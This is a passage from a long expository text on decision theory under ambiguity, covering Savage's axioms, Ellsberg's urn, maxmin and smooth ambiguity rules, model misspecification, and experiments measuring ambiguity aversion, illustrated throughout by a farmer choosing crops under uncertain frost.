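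One reviewer of the 1999 article doubted that such a question had an answer, and thought that people in Chicago would respond with little "more than a blank stare". The objection is fair about correct answers, since the description does not determine the probability of frost, but the theory is about the answers people give. Chevalley and Schaeken tested it with descriptions that used "and", "or" and "if". For each description, they asked for the probabilities that A is true, that A and B are both true, that A is true without B, and that neither is true. For "frost or hail, or both", counting all the models gives ⅔, ⅓, ⅓ and 0. People tended to consider too few possibilities, so their answers were wrong. For example, a farmer who forgot that frost and hail can come together would say ½ for frost. The mental-model theory accounted for most of the answers, although people did worse than in the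 1999 study.

The theory also predicts mistakes that have nothing to do with unclear questions. Suppose that exactly one of these two forecasts is true:

- There will be frost or hail, or both.
- There will be drought or hail, or both.

Hail is impossible, because it would make both forecasts true and only one can be. It still seems likelier than frost because it appears in people's models of both forecasts. On this theory, those models usually represent only what is true, so they leave out the fact that when one forecast is true, the other is false.

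Probabilities found by counting depend on which possibilities are listed, and in *Partition-Edit-Count*, Fox reported experiments in which people's answers also depended on the list. Irrelevant information, small changes of wording and the grouping of events all changed their answers. Fox's account is that people divide the situation into possible events, remove those that new information rules out, and report the share of the remaining events that fits the question. Suppose the farmer has three kinds of seed, A, B and C, and no idea which is hardiest. A trial then shows that A is hardier than C. Three of the six possible orders remain, and A is hardier than B in two of them, so the probability that A is hardier than B is ⅔, but someone who lists only "A is hardier" and "B is hardier" will say ½.

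People can't get a probability by counting when an event is unique and they have evidence that bears on it. Khemlani and colleagues suggested that people then average the evidence. For example, Clinton's experience made her election seem likely, the absence of any earlier woman president made it seem unlikely, and a person who thought of both would settle on "as likely as not". A slower process then turns such feelings into numbers. In their experiments, participants estimated the probability of events such as the music industry accepting a more relaxed copyright law within ten years. The estimates were similar across participants, so they were not arbitrary, but they often broke the laws of probability. Khemlani and colleagues gave the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.7 to snow, 0.7 to freezing weather and 0.3 to both together. The probability of at least one would then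 be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, which leaves −0.1 for neither.

Numbers produced in these ways are evidence of how a person thinks, but other people have little reason to adopt them. If the farmer arrived at ⅓ by listing three kinds of spring, his neighbour can list two kinds and arrive at ½.

### Are Savage's axioms necessary or sufficient for rational belief?

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler concluded in *Rationality of Belief* that satisfying Savage's axioms is neither sufficient for having rational beliefs nor necessary.

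Their argument against sufficiency uses the example of a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his examinations, he updates by Bayes's rule and infers that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him. He may satisfy every axiom, yet he is deluded. Economists don't judge people's tastes, and they extended the same tolerance to beliefs. But a belief, unlike a taste for the smell of tobacco, can conflict with evidence. This half of the case is strong, and Ramsey and Savage would not have disputed it, since both claimed only to give rules of consistency.

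Their argument against necessity is more controversial. They aimed it at the view, common in economics, that a person must have a single probability distribution over the states of Savage's grand world. They did not object to probabilities on a limited list of states, especially when a person has met similar problems before. But if the states describe everything, they also describe any evidence that could help her choose a prior. The notebook of frosts is then part of the state, and she needs a prior from before she read it. The same is true of any earlier evidence, so she has to choose her first prior with no information.

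Many practical problems lie between the two cases in which a number is easy to justify. Bob knows too much about war and peace to call them equally likely, and too little to use a frequency. Gilboa and colleagues thought it could be more rational for him to admit this than to name a number he can't support. They pointed out that scientists should accept what the evidence establishes and refrain from claims it does not support.

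Bob would be reasoning in a circle if he tried to discover his probabilities by examining his preferences, although Savage's theorem seems to allow this, because he has no preference about joining the army until he has formed a view about war. Gilboa and colleagues suspected that people have ready-made preferences mainly in familiar situations, where they could have used frequencies instead.

### The Bayesian reply

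A Bayesian can answer, much as Ramsey did, that Bob must decide whether to enlist no matter what he knows, so he may as well base the decision on probabilities. Gilboa accepted the premise that we can't avoid making decisions.

But one forced choice does not create the complete ranking of acts that Savage's P1 requires. Gilboa and colleagues added that completeness differs from Savage's other axioms. If the farmer has a reason to prefer one crop to a second and a reason to prefer the second to a third, transitivity gives her a reason to prefer the first to the third. Completeness requires her to have a preference but gives her no reason for any particular one. She could drop completeness, or keep it and weaken another axiom, such as P2.

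The second part of the reply is that incoherent choices expose people to losses, as Dutch books show. Gilboa and colleagues answered that the victim's real mistake is to overlook the later trades, and that people would notice the trap long before it ruined them. This does not address Ramsey's point that the victim values the same thing in two ways. A better answer is that the newcomer who named different prices for buying and selling the frost ticket was safe from a sure loss. The threat of a Dutch book is therefore a good reason to make one's probabilities coherent, but not to have an exact probability for everything.

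According to an evolutionary version of the argument, people who violate the axioms do worse over time and either die out or are not imitated. Gilboa and colleagues thought this argument was strongest for situations that recur. We may well have evolved to judge whether meat is rotten, but we have had no chance to evolve good judgment about global warming.

The critics' position also has a weakness, because telling Bob that he lacks the evidence for a probability does not tell him whether to enlist. If he drops the prior, he needs another rule, which means giving up an axiom he may have found attractive. Gilboa described this as a trade-off between arbitrary numbers and weaker axioms, and thought reasonable people may settle it differently.

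Gilboa also gave an example that favours the Bayesian. As a juror, he votes to acquit a man accused of murdering his girlfriend, because the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt. He then learns that his daughter has a date with the same man, and forbids it. In court he may rely only on what he could justify to others, but in protecting his daughter he may also use his distrust of the man. So a person may act on a probability that would not convince anyone else, provided that it reflects something she has noticed, even weak evidence such as the man's manner in court. The word "Arbodytes" gives her no such evidence.

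The farmer can find out how much this dispute affects her choice by trying several priors. With the notebook, she gets 0.31 if she treats all values of θ as equally likely and 0.33 if she treats all values of θ² as equally likely. Both are below 0.4, so she can plant the tender crop without deciding between them. With only her three remembered springs, she gets 0.33 if she counts them equally and 0.45 if she weights them by similarity. Her choice of crop then depends on three similarity judgments that she has no data to check.

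## Decisions that no single probability explains

The farmer with data from only three springs could decline to choose between 0.33 and 0.45. Suppose she asks the older people in the valley, whose estimates of the chance of frost range from 0.2 to 0.5, and has no reason to trust one more than another. The tender crop is worth 80 if the chance is 0.2 and 50 if it is 0.5, while the hardy crop is worth 60 in either case.

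Her position is not unusual. For *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011), Gilboa and Marinacci looked up the ten-year risk of heart disease for an imaginary 70-year-old smoker on five medical websites. Two gave 25%, and the others gave 27%, 50% and 53%. Economists call uncertainty about which probability is right *ambiguity*. A Bayesian deals with it by averaging the estimates into one number. Many economists now think a sensible person may refuse to do this, largely because of a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

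### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person can bet on the colour of one ball to be drawn from the urn.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know that 30 balls are red, while the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow.

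No probability fits both choices. If people bet on whatever they think more likely, the first choice means that

P(red) > P(black),

and the second means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first.

The only fact about utilities that the argument uses is that winning is better than not winning. It never multiplies a utility by a probability, so the remedy for Allais's choices fails here. Someone who squares her probabilities before using them still prefers the larger chance of a given prize, so she can't make both of Ellsberg's choices either. Ellsberg's choices therefore rule out probabilistic sophistication as well as expected utility. The two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, and changing that common payment from 0 to 10 reverses the preference. This violates Savage's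 P2 and also the stronger version of P4 that Machina and Schmeidler used in place of P2.

A Bayesian can reply that nothing favours black over yellow, so each should have a chance of 30 in 90, which makes a bet on black as good as a bet on red. Gilboa and Marinacci found this appeal to symmetry tempting for urns, but most real problems lack that symmetry. The stronger case for Ellsberg's choices therefore comes from problems like the farmer's, of which the urn is a simplified version.

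### Choosing by the worst case

The best-known replacement for a single probability is *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The decision maker has a set C of probabilities, calculates the expected utility of an act under each one, and values the act at the lowest result:

V(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of the expected utility of f under p.

If C contains every chance of frost from 0.2 to 0.5, the tender crop is worth 50, so the farmer plants the hardy crop. At the urn, where the chance of black can be anything from 0 to ⅔, the same rule gives values of 3.33 for red, 0 for black, 3.33 for "red or yellow" and 6.67 for "black or yellow". These values produce both of Ellsberg's choices, red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

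Maxmin weakens the independence axiom. Suppose a third crop, winter cabbage, is worth 90 after a frost and 40 otherwise. Its lowest expected utility is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50, so the farmer finds it as good as the tender crop. Suppose also that a fair coin, tossed after the spring, decides which of the two harvests she receives. This mixture is worth (0 + 90) ÷ 2 = 45 in a frost and (100 + 40) ÷ 2 = 70 without one, so its lowest expected utility is 57.5. Under independence, a mixture of two equally good acts can't be better than either. The farmer prefers the mixture because the tender crop does worst when frost is likely and the cabbage does worst when frost is unlikely, so each protects her against the other's worst case.

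Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced independence with a weaker axiom, *certainty independence*, which applies only to mixtures with a constant act, because these provide no hedge against uncertainty. They also added *uncertainty aversion*, which requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either act.

It may seem excessive to consider only the worst case. Under the alpha rule, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, she puts a weight α on the worst expected utility and 1 − α on the best. The tender crop is then worth

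50α + 80(1 − α) = 80 − 30α,

and she plants it if α is below ⅔. This rule keeps certainty independence but gives up uncertainty aversion, since a person who puts much weight on the best case may dislike a mixture that protects her against the worst.

### Weights that need not add up to 1

In another 1989 paper, Schmeidler kept a single number for each event but no longer required the numbers for mutually exclusive events to add up to the number for their union. He called this assignment of numbers a *capacity*. It gives 0 to an impossible event and 1 to a certain one, and if one event implies another, the second gets a number at least as large as the first.

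The decision maker values an act by starting with its worst utility and adding each step up to a better one, multiplied by the weight of the event that she gets at least that better utility. Suppose the farmer gives frost a weight of 0.2 and no frost a weight of 0.5. The tender crop is then worth 0 + 100 × 0.5 = 50, and the cabbage is worth 40 + 50 × 0.2 = 50. This calculation is a *Choquet integral*, named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet. It resembles the rule that fitted Allais's choices, which used squared probabilities as weights, except that these weights need not come from any probability.

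The values agree with maxmin because of a connection that Ozbek (2026) describes in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*. If a capacity is *convex*, which for two states means that their weights add up to at most 1, the Choquet value is the lowest expected utility among all probabilities that give each event at least its weight. With weights of 0.2 for frost and 0.5 for no frost, these are the probabilities that put the chance of frost between 0.2 and 0.5. Weights that add up to more than 1 describe someone attracted to ambiguity. If the farmer gave frost a weight of 0.5 and no frost a weight of 0.8, she would value the tender crop at 80.

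Schmeidler's version of independence applies only to acts whose outcomes put the states in the same order, from best to worst. The tender crop does better without frost and the cabbage does better with it, so the axiom permits the newcomer to prefer a mixture of the two. Her matching probabilities are the weights she gives to the events. She matched frost at 40 balls and no frost at 40, so each has a weight of 0.4, and she would value the tender crop at only 40.

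### Averaging with a penalty for spread

In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that uses every probability in the set. The decision maker has a weight μ(p) for how plausible she finds each p. She works out the expected utility of an act under each p, transforms it by an increasing function φ, and averages the results:

V(f) = the sum, over all p, of μ(p) × φ(expected utility of f under p).

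If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility with an averaged probability. If φ bends downwards, the decision maker dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from one probability to another, just as a person whose utility function for money bends downwards dislikes risk.

Suppose the farmer considers only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.5 and finds them equally plausible. The tender crop then has an expected utility of 80 or 50. The table gives the sure utility that she would find as good as planting the tender crop, under four choices of φ.

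| φ(x) | Value of the tender crop | Crop she plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 65.0 | Tender |
| Square root of x | 64.1 | Tender |
| −exp(−x/10) | 56.4 | Hardy |
| −exp(−x) | 50.7 | Hardy |

For the square root, the average of √80 and √50 is about 8.01, and squaring that gives 64.1. With the last function, she is nearly as cautious as under maxmin.

The *smooth rule*, as economists call it, applies expected utility twice, once to acts when the probability is known and once to bets on which probability is right. It drops the assumption that a person combines these two layers of uncertainty into one. If she did combine them, she would treat an even chance that the probability is 0.2 or 0.5 as a probability of 0.35, and the curvature of φ would make no difference.

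### Leaving the crops unranked

The American economist Truman Bewley kept independence and dropped completeness. In his 1986 theory, the farmer prefers one act to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability in her set. The tender crop is better than the hardy one at 0.2 and worse at 0.5, so she has no preference between them. If the hardy harvest were worth 45, she would prefer the tender crop, because its expected utility is at least 50 under every probability in her set. Gilboa and Marinacci found the same idea in Pascal's wager of 1670. An infinite reward makes a pious life better however small the probability that God exists, so Pascal's reader doesn't need to know the exact probability.

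Bewley's rule permits Ellsberg's choices but doesn't explain them, because it leaves each pair of bets unranked. Bewley suggested that in such cases people stay with what they already have. If one farmer has always planted the hardy crop and another the tender crop, each would keep doing so, even if they have identical opinions about frost.

In 2010, Gilboa, Schmeidler and two colleagues combined Bewley's rule and maxmin by giving one person two rankings. Her incomplete ranking contains only the preferences she could defend to anyone, and her complete ranking determines what she chooses. The complete ranking keeps every preference in the incomplete one. When she can't defend a preference between an uncertain act and a sure outcome, she follows a rule called *caution* and takes the sure outcome. The hardy crop is a constant act, so caution leads her to choose it. On this account, maxmin is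 a policy for cases in which she has no preference she could defend, and she can follow it without believing that the worst will happen.

### How much ambiguity she sees, and how much she minds it

Suppose one farmer thinks the chance of frost could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5 and follows the alpha rule with a weight of ⅔ on the worst case. Another thinks the chance is between 0.3 and 0.4 and follows maxmin. For any act that is better without frost, both calculate as if the chance of frost were 0.4. For any act that is better with frost, both calculate as if it were 0.3. They agree on every choice that depends only on the weather, although the first farmer's range is three times as wide as the second's.

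The difference between a farmer's beliefs and her attitude to ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to learn from her or advise her. Better records should narrow the range of frost probabilities she considers possible, but they give her no reason to mind the remaining ambiguity less. A neighbour who infers her opinion of frost from her choices would again mistake part of her attitude to ambiguity for belief.

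Some comparisons avoid the problem by looking only at behaviour. One person is more averse to uncertainty than another if, whenever she takes an uncertain act over a sure outcome, the other does too. This definition, from the economists Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci, ranks people without explaining why they differ. A capacity has the same limit. Ozbek notes that it may change because a person sees more ambiguity, minds it more, or both. Theorists also interpret the set in the maxmin rule in different ways. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) usually treat it as the probabilities a person thinks possible, but they also allow a reading in which a larger set simply means more aversion.

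The smooth rule formally separates the two, with μ describing what she thinks and φ how she reacts. It is harder to establish whether an observer can tell them apart by her choices. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) studies this question for cases in which the states reveal which probability was right. Suppose the farmer's range comes from one gap in her mental model. She doesn't know whether the far end of the valley drains cold air or traps it. The chance of frost is 0.2 if the air drains and 0.5 if it is trapped. A surveyor will find out which is true after the harvest, so an observer can offer her payments that depend on both the weather and the surveyor's finding.

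The observer starts from a sure outcome and shifts small amounts between states. If the valley traps the air, she will exchange a unit after a frost for a unit without one, in either direction. If the air drains, she will exchange four units after a frost for one without. From these rates, the observer can infer that she gives frost a probability of 0.5 if the valley traps the air and 0.2 if the air drains. But when φ bends downwards, no fixed rate leaves her indifferent to shifts in both directions between "traps" and "drains", because either shift makes her outcome depend on which model is right. The observer can infer her weights on the models and the bend in φ from the compensation she demands for such shifts. Ozbek's complete characterization requires at least three models that can be told apart by which state occurs. Bets on frost alone would not be enough, since frost can occur under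 either model.

Another example, from Mark Machina, suggests that some people dislike a kind of ambiguity that these rules overlook. Akita and Nakamura use it to motivate a different theory. In the example, a box holds 100 balls, of which 50 are red or blue and 50 are green or purple.

| | Red | Blue | Green | Purple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
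| Bet 3 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Many people prefer bet 2 to bet 1 and bet 3 to bet 4. Bet 2 depends only on the split between green and purple, whereas bet 1 depends on both splits. Maxmin can't account for these preferences if the decision maker considers every composition possible and values money in proportion to its amount. In that case, every bet is worth 50 in its worst case, which has no blue or green balls, so maxmin ranks the bets equally. Most other standard rules also exclude these preferences.

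In Akita and Nakamura's theory, she can narrow her set of probabilities through effort, such as thinking harder, before she applies maxmin. She can put all that effort into green and purple with Bet 2, but must divide it between two splits with Bet 1, so Bet 1 is worth less to her. If the theory is right, the ambiguity a person sees depends partly on what she is choosing between, and no single set of probabilities describes her.

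### When every model may be wrong

All these rules assume that the right probability is in the set, which the farmer may doubt. Her model concerns cold air on clear, still nights, but a freezing wind from the north would also kill the tender crop. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) developed a theory for a decision maker who takes her models seriously but fears that none of them is correct. They call the models she has reasons for *structured* and all other probabilities *unstructured*. She uses the unstructured ones only to test how badly an act could turn out if her models were wrong.

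Let Q be the set of structured models. In the most tractable version of the theory, an act is worth

V(f) = the minimum, over every probability p, of [(expected utility of f under p) + λ × (distance from p to the nearest model in Q)].

The distance is *relative entropy*. If the chance of frost is p and a model puts it at q, the distance is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is 0 when p equals q and grows as they move apart. λ measures how much she trusts her models, so a lower λ means she is more afraid that they are wrong. As λ grows without limit, only the models in Q count, and the rule becomes maxmin.

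Suppose the farmer has a single model, which gives frost a chance of 0.3. Under expected utility, the tender crop is worth 70. If λ is 100, the minimum is at a chance of frost of about 0.54, where the expected utility is 46.2 and the distance adds 12.2. The tender crop is then worth only 58.4, so she plants the hardy one. With only one model, she has no ambiguity about which of her models is right, so a rule that adjusted only for that ambiguity would have had her plant the tender crop. If Q contained every chance of frost from 0.2 to 0.5, the tender crop would be worth about 38, compared with 50 under maxmin.

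Allowing for this fear means giving up more of independence than maxmin does. Keep the single model and the λ of 100, and suppose that a coin toss after the spring will ruin the farmer half the time whatever she plants. Averaged over the toss, the hardy crop is now worth 30. The tender crop yields 0 or 50, which the same calculation values at 32.2, so she switches to it. Certainty independence rules out the switch, because ruin is the same sure outcome for both crops. The weaker axiom that replaces it lets her preference change with the share of the sure outcome, but not with how good that outcome is. The switch makes some sense, since an error in her model can do less damage when half as much is at stake.

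Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes ambiguity from misspecification by whether a person expects that enough further evidence would lead her to one of her models. She expects this under ambiguity but lacks that confidence under misspecification. Formenti compares this to Savage's distinction between the small world a person has described and the grand world she has not.

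The theory does not supply λ, however. The farmer's choice changes at a λ of about 115, and she couldn't determine from forty springs of records or a knowledge of cold air which side of 115 her λ should be on. She no longer has to defend a probability of frost, but she can't defend her λ either. It is at least an explicit measure of her caution, whereas a Bayesian with the same worry would have to raise her probability of frost and call the increase a belief.

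### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

Ellsberg thought his choices reasonable, and most theorists who built rules to fit them agreed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argued that the choices are mistakes. They used a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational for a person if she doesn't regret it after someone analyses it for her without giving her new information. They thought a single bet on an urn passes this test too easily, and that she should also see what her preferences imply when she makes several decisions in turn and learns something in between. They aimed the argument at theories that keep a complete ranking of options and treat aversion to ambiguity as a taste, and they exempted Bewley's theory.

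Their examples rest on a conflict between keeping a plan and ignoring prizes that can no longer be won. Before a ball is drawn from Ellsberg's urn, a person plans whether to bet on red or on black, knowing that she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she has to act. If yellow pays nothing, she plans to bet on red. If yellow pays 10 whichever colour she picks, she plans to bet on black, because she then wins on "black or yellow". Suppose she then learns that the ball is not yellow. What yellow would have paid no longer affects anything she can receive, so the two situations are now the same. If she ignores that prize, she makes the same choice in both and abandons one of her plans.

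Suppose she follows maxmin and updates every probability in her set. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red lies between ⅓ and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and ⅔. She therefore bets on red, whatever she had planned. Al-Najjar and Weinstein turned this into a sure loss. Suppose she can either take "red or yellow" for free or pay a fee of 1 for a bet in which yellow pays 10 and she chooses between red and black later. She pays the fee because she plans to end up with "black or yellow", which she values at 6.67 − 1 = 5.67 after the fee, against 3.33 for "red or yellow". But she then switches to red, so in every state she ends up with 1 less than if she had taken "red or yellow" for free.

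She avoids the loss if she foresees the switch, but then she turns down free information. Suppose that yellow pays 10, and that she can choose her colour with or without first hearing whether the ball is yellow. She will bet on black if she doesn't hear, a prospect she values at 6.67, but on red if she does, which she values in advance at 3.33. She would therefore pay up to 3.33 to avoid hearing a fact that bears on her bet.

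In a reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, their Northwestern colleague Marciano Siniscalchi agreed that nobody should call the sure loss rational. But he denied that the person who foresees her switch dislikes information. If she could hear the news and also commit to black, she would be indifferent between hearing it and not hearing it, since either way she would get "black or yellow". She pays to stay uninformed because that holds her to her plan. In general, information can't make her worse off if she can also commit, since she could commit to ignoring it.

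This answers the charge of aversion to information, though it leaves her with a problem that a Bayesian doesn't have. A Bayesian never needs to bind herself, because evidence she expected in advance never turns her against her own plan. Siniscalchi accepted that there is a price. Under the usual way of combining plans and outcomes, Savage's P2 and his rule for updating are together equivalent to two properties:

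- *consequentialism*, which means that her choice at any point depends only on what can still happen;
- *dynamic consistency*, which means that she carries out the plan she judged best at the start.

Anyone who violates P2 must give up part of at least one. He held that a person who has thought this through and still makes Ellsberg's choices has made a trade-off, and that critics who find that trade-off embarrassing are expressing their own preferences. Savage had conceded much the same about people who stand by Allais's choices.

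The other solutions have drawbacks too. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed keeping dynamic consistency and giving up consequentialism. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected that someone who follows this approach takes account of sunk costs. Suppose she can pay 3 in advance to raise the prize on yellow from 0 to 10. She pays, plans to bet on black, and still does so when she learns that the ball isn't yellow. If the price had been 4, she would have refused to pay, and on learning that the ball isn't yellow she would bet on red. Yet whether she paid changes neither the remaining balls nor the difference between the bets. Siniscalchi did not find the example especially compelling, but he shared some of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's misgivings about the approach.

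Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider kept consequentialism and limited which sets of probabilities a person may have, so that she never changes her plans when the expected news arrives. For the urn, her set would have to combine every possible chance of "not yellow", from ⅓ to 1, with every possible chance of red given "not yellow", also from ⅓ to 1. The lowest chance of red would then be ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, although she knows it is ⅓. With this set, "black or yellow" is worth 0 and "red or yellow" is worth 3.33, so she no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice. Their approach has been the most popular in applications, but in this case it keeps her to her plans by giving up the behaviour the theory was meant to justify.

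Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggested why Ellsberg's choices feel right. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet on an urn of unknown contents may have filled it himself, so it is wise to assume the worst. People carry this habit over to experiments in which nobody can alter the odds. On this view, the farmer should be wary of a merchant selling tickets on frost but should not assume the worst about the frost itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made a related distinction between other people's choices and the weather.

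The explanation is plausible for urns. It is less convincing for a person who can only put the chance of frost between 0.2 and 0.5 and prefers a harvest she can count on, since she can prefer this without imagining that anyone is working against her. The arguments about changing plans also don't affect her if she plants once and learns nothing useful before the harvest. Maxmin then lowers her expected utility by 10 if the chance of frost is 0.3, and raises it by 10 if the chance is 0.5. Once she has heaters and hears a forecast every evening, she makes a series of decisions with news in between, and she must choose whether to keep her plans or judge each night by what can still happen.

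## Testing whether people and machines act on probabilities

Experiments have confirmed only part of the pattern in Ellsberg's thought experiment. A 2015 survey by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen found that people tend to avoid ambiguity when they have a moderate or good chance of winning, but often prefer it when a win is unlikely or when they stand to lose.

One or two choices between urns also can't show why a person makes them. Someone whose choices fit no single probability may dislike ambiguity or may be choosing carelessly, and an experimenter needs many choices from the same person to tell which.

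### Ellsberg's urn as an investment problem

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed choices from an experiment that David Ahn and three colleagues published in 2014. Each of 154 subjects divided a budget among three securities 50 times. Exactly one of three states would occur, and each security paid one token in its own state and nothing in the other two. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of ⅓ and that the other two shared the remaining ⅔ in unknown proportions. These are the odds of Ellsberg's urn, so the securities can be called red, black and yellow, where red pays in the state whose probability is known.

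A computer drew new prices at random for each round. A subject who bought equal amounts of black and yellow received the same payment in either state, so she could avoid ambiguity completely if she was willing to pay for it.

Suppose that a subject has 100 to spend in each of two rounds.

| | Black | Red | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price in round 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Amount she buys | 20 | 30 | 5 |
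| Price in round 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Amount she buys | 5 | 30 | 20 |

In round 1 she buys more red than black, although red costs twice as much. Swapping the two amounts, to 30 black and 20 red, would have saved her 10. If she thought black at least as likely as red, the swap would have been better, so she must give black a probability below ⅓. By the same reasoning, her choice in round 2 implies that she gives yellow a probability below ⅓. But black and yellow together have a probability of ⅔, so no single set of probabilities fits both rounds. Maxmin fits them, for a suitable utility function, because under that rule she gives extra weight to whichever of black and yellow would pay her less.

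The experimenters paid each subject for one randomly chosen round. This common method can distort the results, because a subject who considers all her decisions together can use the random draw as a hedge, like the coin toss between the tender crop and the cabbage. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment with Ellsberg's urns in which paying this way roughly halved the measured aversion to ambiguity. They thought the distortion was much less of a concern in this experiment, because subjects saw one budget at a time and could not plan a hedge across budgets they had not seen.

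### Four tests of consistency

Dembo and colleagues measured consistency with an index that the economist Sydney Afriat introduced in the 1970s. Suppose a subject has 100 to spend in each of two rounds. In the first, she buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost 95. In the second, she buys B when A would have cost 90. Each time she could have bought the other bundle and kept some money, so her choices contradict each other. If we cut both budgets by slightly more than 5%, she can no longer afford B in the first round, and the contradiction disappears. Her score is therefore 0.95, whereas a perfectly consistent subject scores 1.

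The same index can measure how closely her choices fit a particular theory. There were four tests, each stricter than the one before:

- The basic test asks whether any utility function on bundles fits her choices, provided that more tokens are always better. It involves no probabilities.
- The ambiguity test also requires her to treat black and yellow alike and to respect the known odds. For example, she must prefer 10 tokens on both black and yellow and 5 on red to 5 on both and 10 on red. Maxmin, the alpha rule and the smooth rule all meet these requirements if they treat black and yellow alike.
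- The single-probability test requires probabilistic sophistication, with a probability of ⅓ for each state.
- The expected-utility test requires her to maximize expected utility with those probabilities.

The subject in the table scores 1 on the basic test and the ambiguity test. She scores 0.90 on the single-probability test because the swapped purchase costs 90, and her budget has to be cut that far before she can't afford it. The drop from 1 to 0.90 reflects the part of her behaviour that a theory of ambiguity can explain and a single probability can't.

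Dembo and colleagues also tested the alpha rule by itself. In this experiment it values a bundle at

⅔ × α × u(smaller of black and yellow) + ⅓ × u(red) + ⅔ × (1 − α) × u(larger of black and yellow),

which is ordinary expected utility when α is ½. They allowed any α and any increasing u. They did not test the smooth rule separately, because its several unknown functions make a comparable test impractical, but its score can't be higher than the ambiguity score.

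### How the 154 subjects scored

Only 20 subjects had perfect scores on the basic test, and none did on the expected-utility test. The table gives the percentage of subjects who scored above each of three thresholds.

| | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 53.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Alpha rule | 70.8 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Single probability | 66.2 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
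| Better of alpha rule and single probability | 74.0 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| Ambiguity test (all multiple-prior rules) | 83.1 | 68.2 | 38.3 |

No theory fit every subject. The alpha rule fit better for 42.9% of subjects, a single probability fit better for 44.8%, and the two tied for the rest. One subject, who bought nearly equal amounts of the black and yellow securities in almost every round, scored 0.94 on the basic test and 0.93 on the ambiguity test, but only 0.66 on the expected-utility test. Another subject, who nearly always put everything into the cheapest security, scored 0.99 on the expected-utility test.

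The ambiguity test is looser than the single-probability test, so scores on it must be at least as high. To check whether the improvement came only from this looseness, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random but had the same single-probability scores as the real ones. The simulated subjects' scores rose less on the looser test. The real subjects therefore departed from a single probability in the way that theories of ambiguity allow, which careless choice would not produce. On average, scores were about as high with equal probabilities as with any probability other than ⅓ for black.

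In a companion experiment, 168 subjects made the same kind of choices but knew that each of the three states had a probability of ⅓. Their scores on the basic, single-probability and expected-utility tests were statistically indistinguishable from those of the 154 subjects who were not given all the probabilities. So people fell short of expected utility by about the same amount whether or not they knew all the probabilities.

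In the experiment where two of the odds were missing, the multiple-prior rules could account for more than half of the departure from expected utility in 80 of the 154 subjects. In the experiment with known odds, most of the departure came from choices that contradicted each other or wasted money under any sensible theory, so another theory could explain less of it.

The best value of α was typically slightly above ½, which suggests mild aversion to ambiguity. But this value doesn't separate how much ambiguity subjects saw from how much they minded it, just as the two farmers made the same choices from different ranges of probabilities.

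These results also don't imply that subjects had a probability for black before they chose. The experimenters told them that red had a probability of ⅓ and gave them no reason to treat black and yellow differently. A subject could therefore divide the remaining ⅔ equally between black and yellow, but the farmer can't calculate a probability of frost this way.

### Measuring attitudes to ambiguity about the weather

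For natural events, the experimenter doesn't know what probabilities a person ought to have. If the farmer is indifferent between betting on frost and betting on a draw with only 20 winning balls in 100, she may think frost unlikely or she may dislike betting on it. In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (2018), Aurélien Baillon and colleagues found a way to cancel her beliefs out of the measurement.

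Their method divides the possibilities into three events, such as a first frost in April, a first frost in May, and no frost. The experimenter finds a matching probability for each event and each pair of events by comparing bets on the weather with bets on known chances. If the farmer maximizes expected utility, the matching probabilities for the three events add up to 1 whatever she believes, so their average is ⅓. Each event belongs to two pairs, so the matching probabilities for the three pairs add up to 2, and their average is ⅔.

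Let s be the average for single events and c the average for pairs. One index measures aversion to ambiguity:

b = 1 − s − c.

The other measures *insensitivity*, the tendency to treat likely and unlikely events too much alike:

a = 3 × (⅓ − (c − s)).

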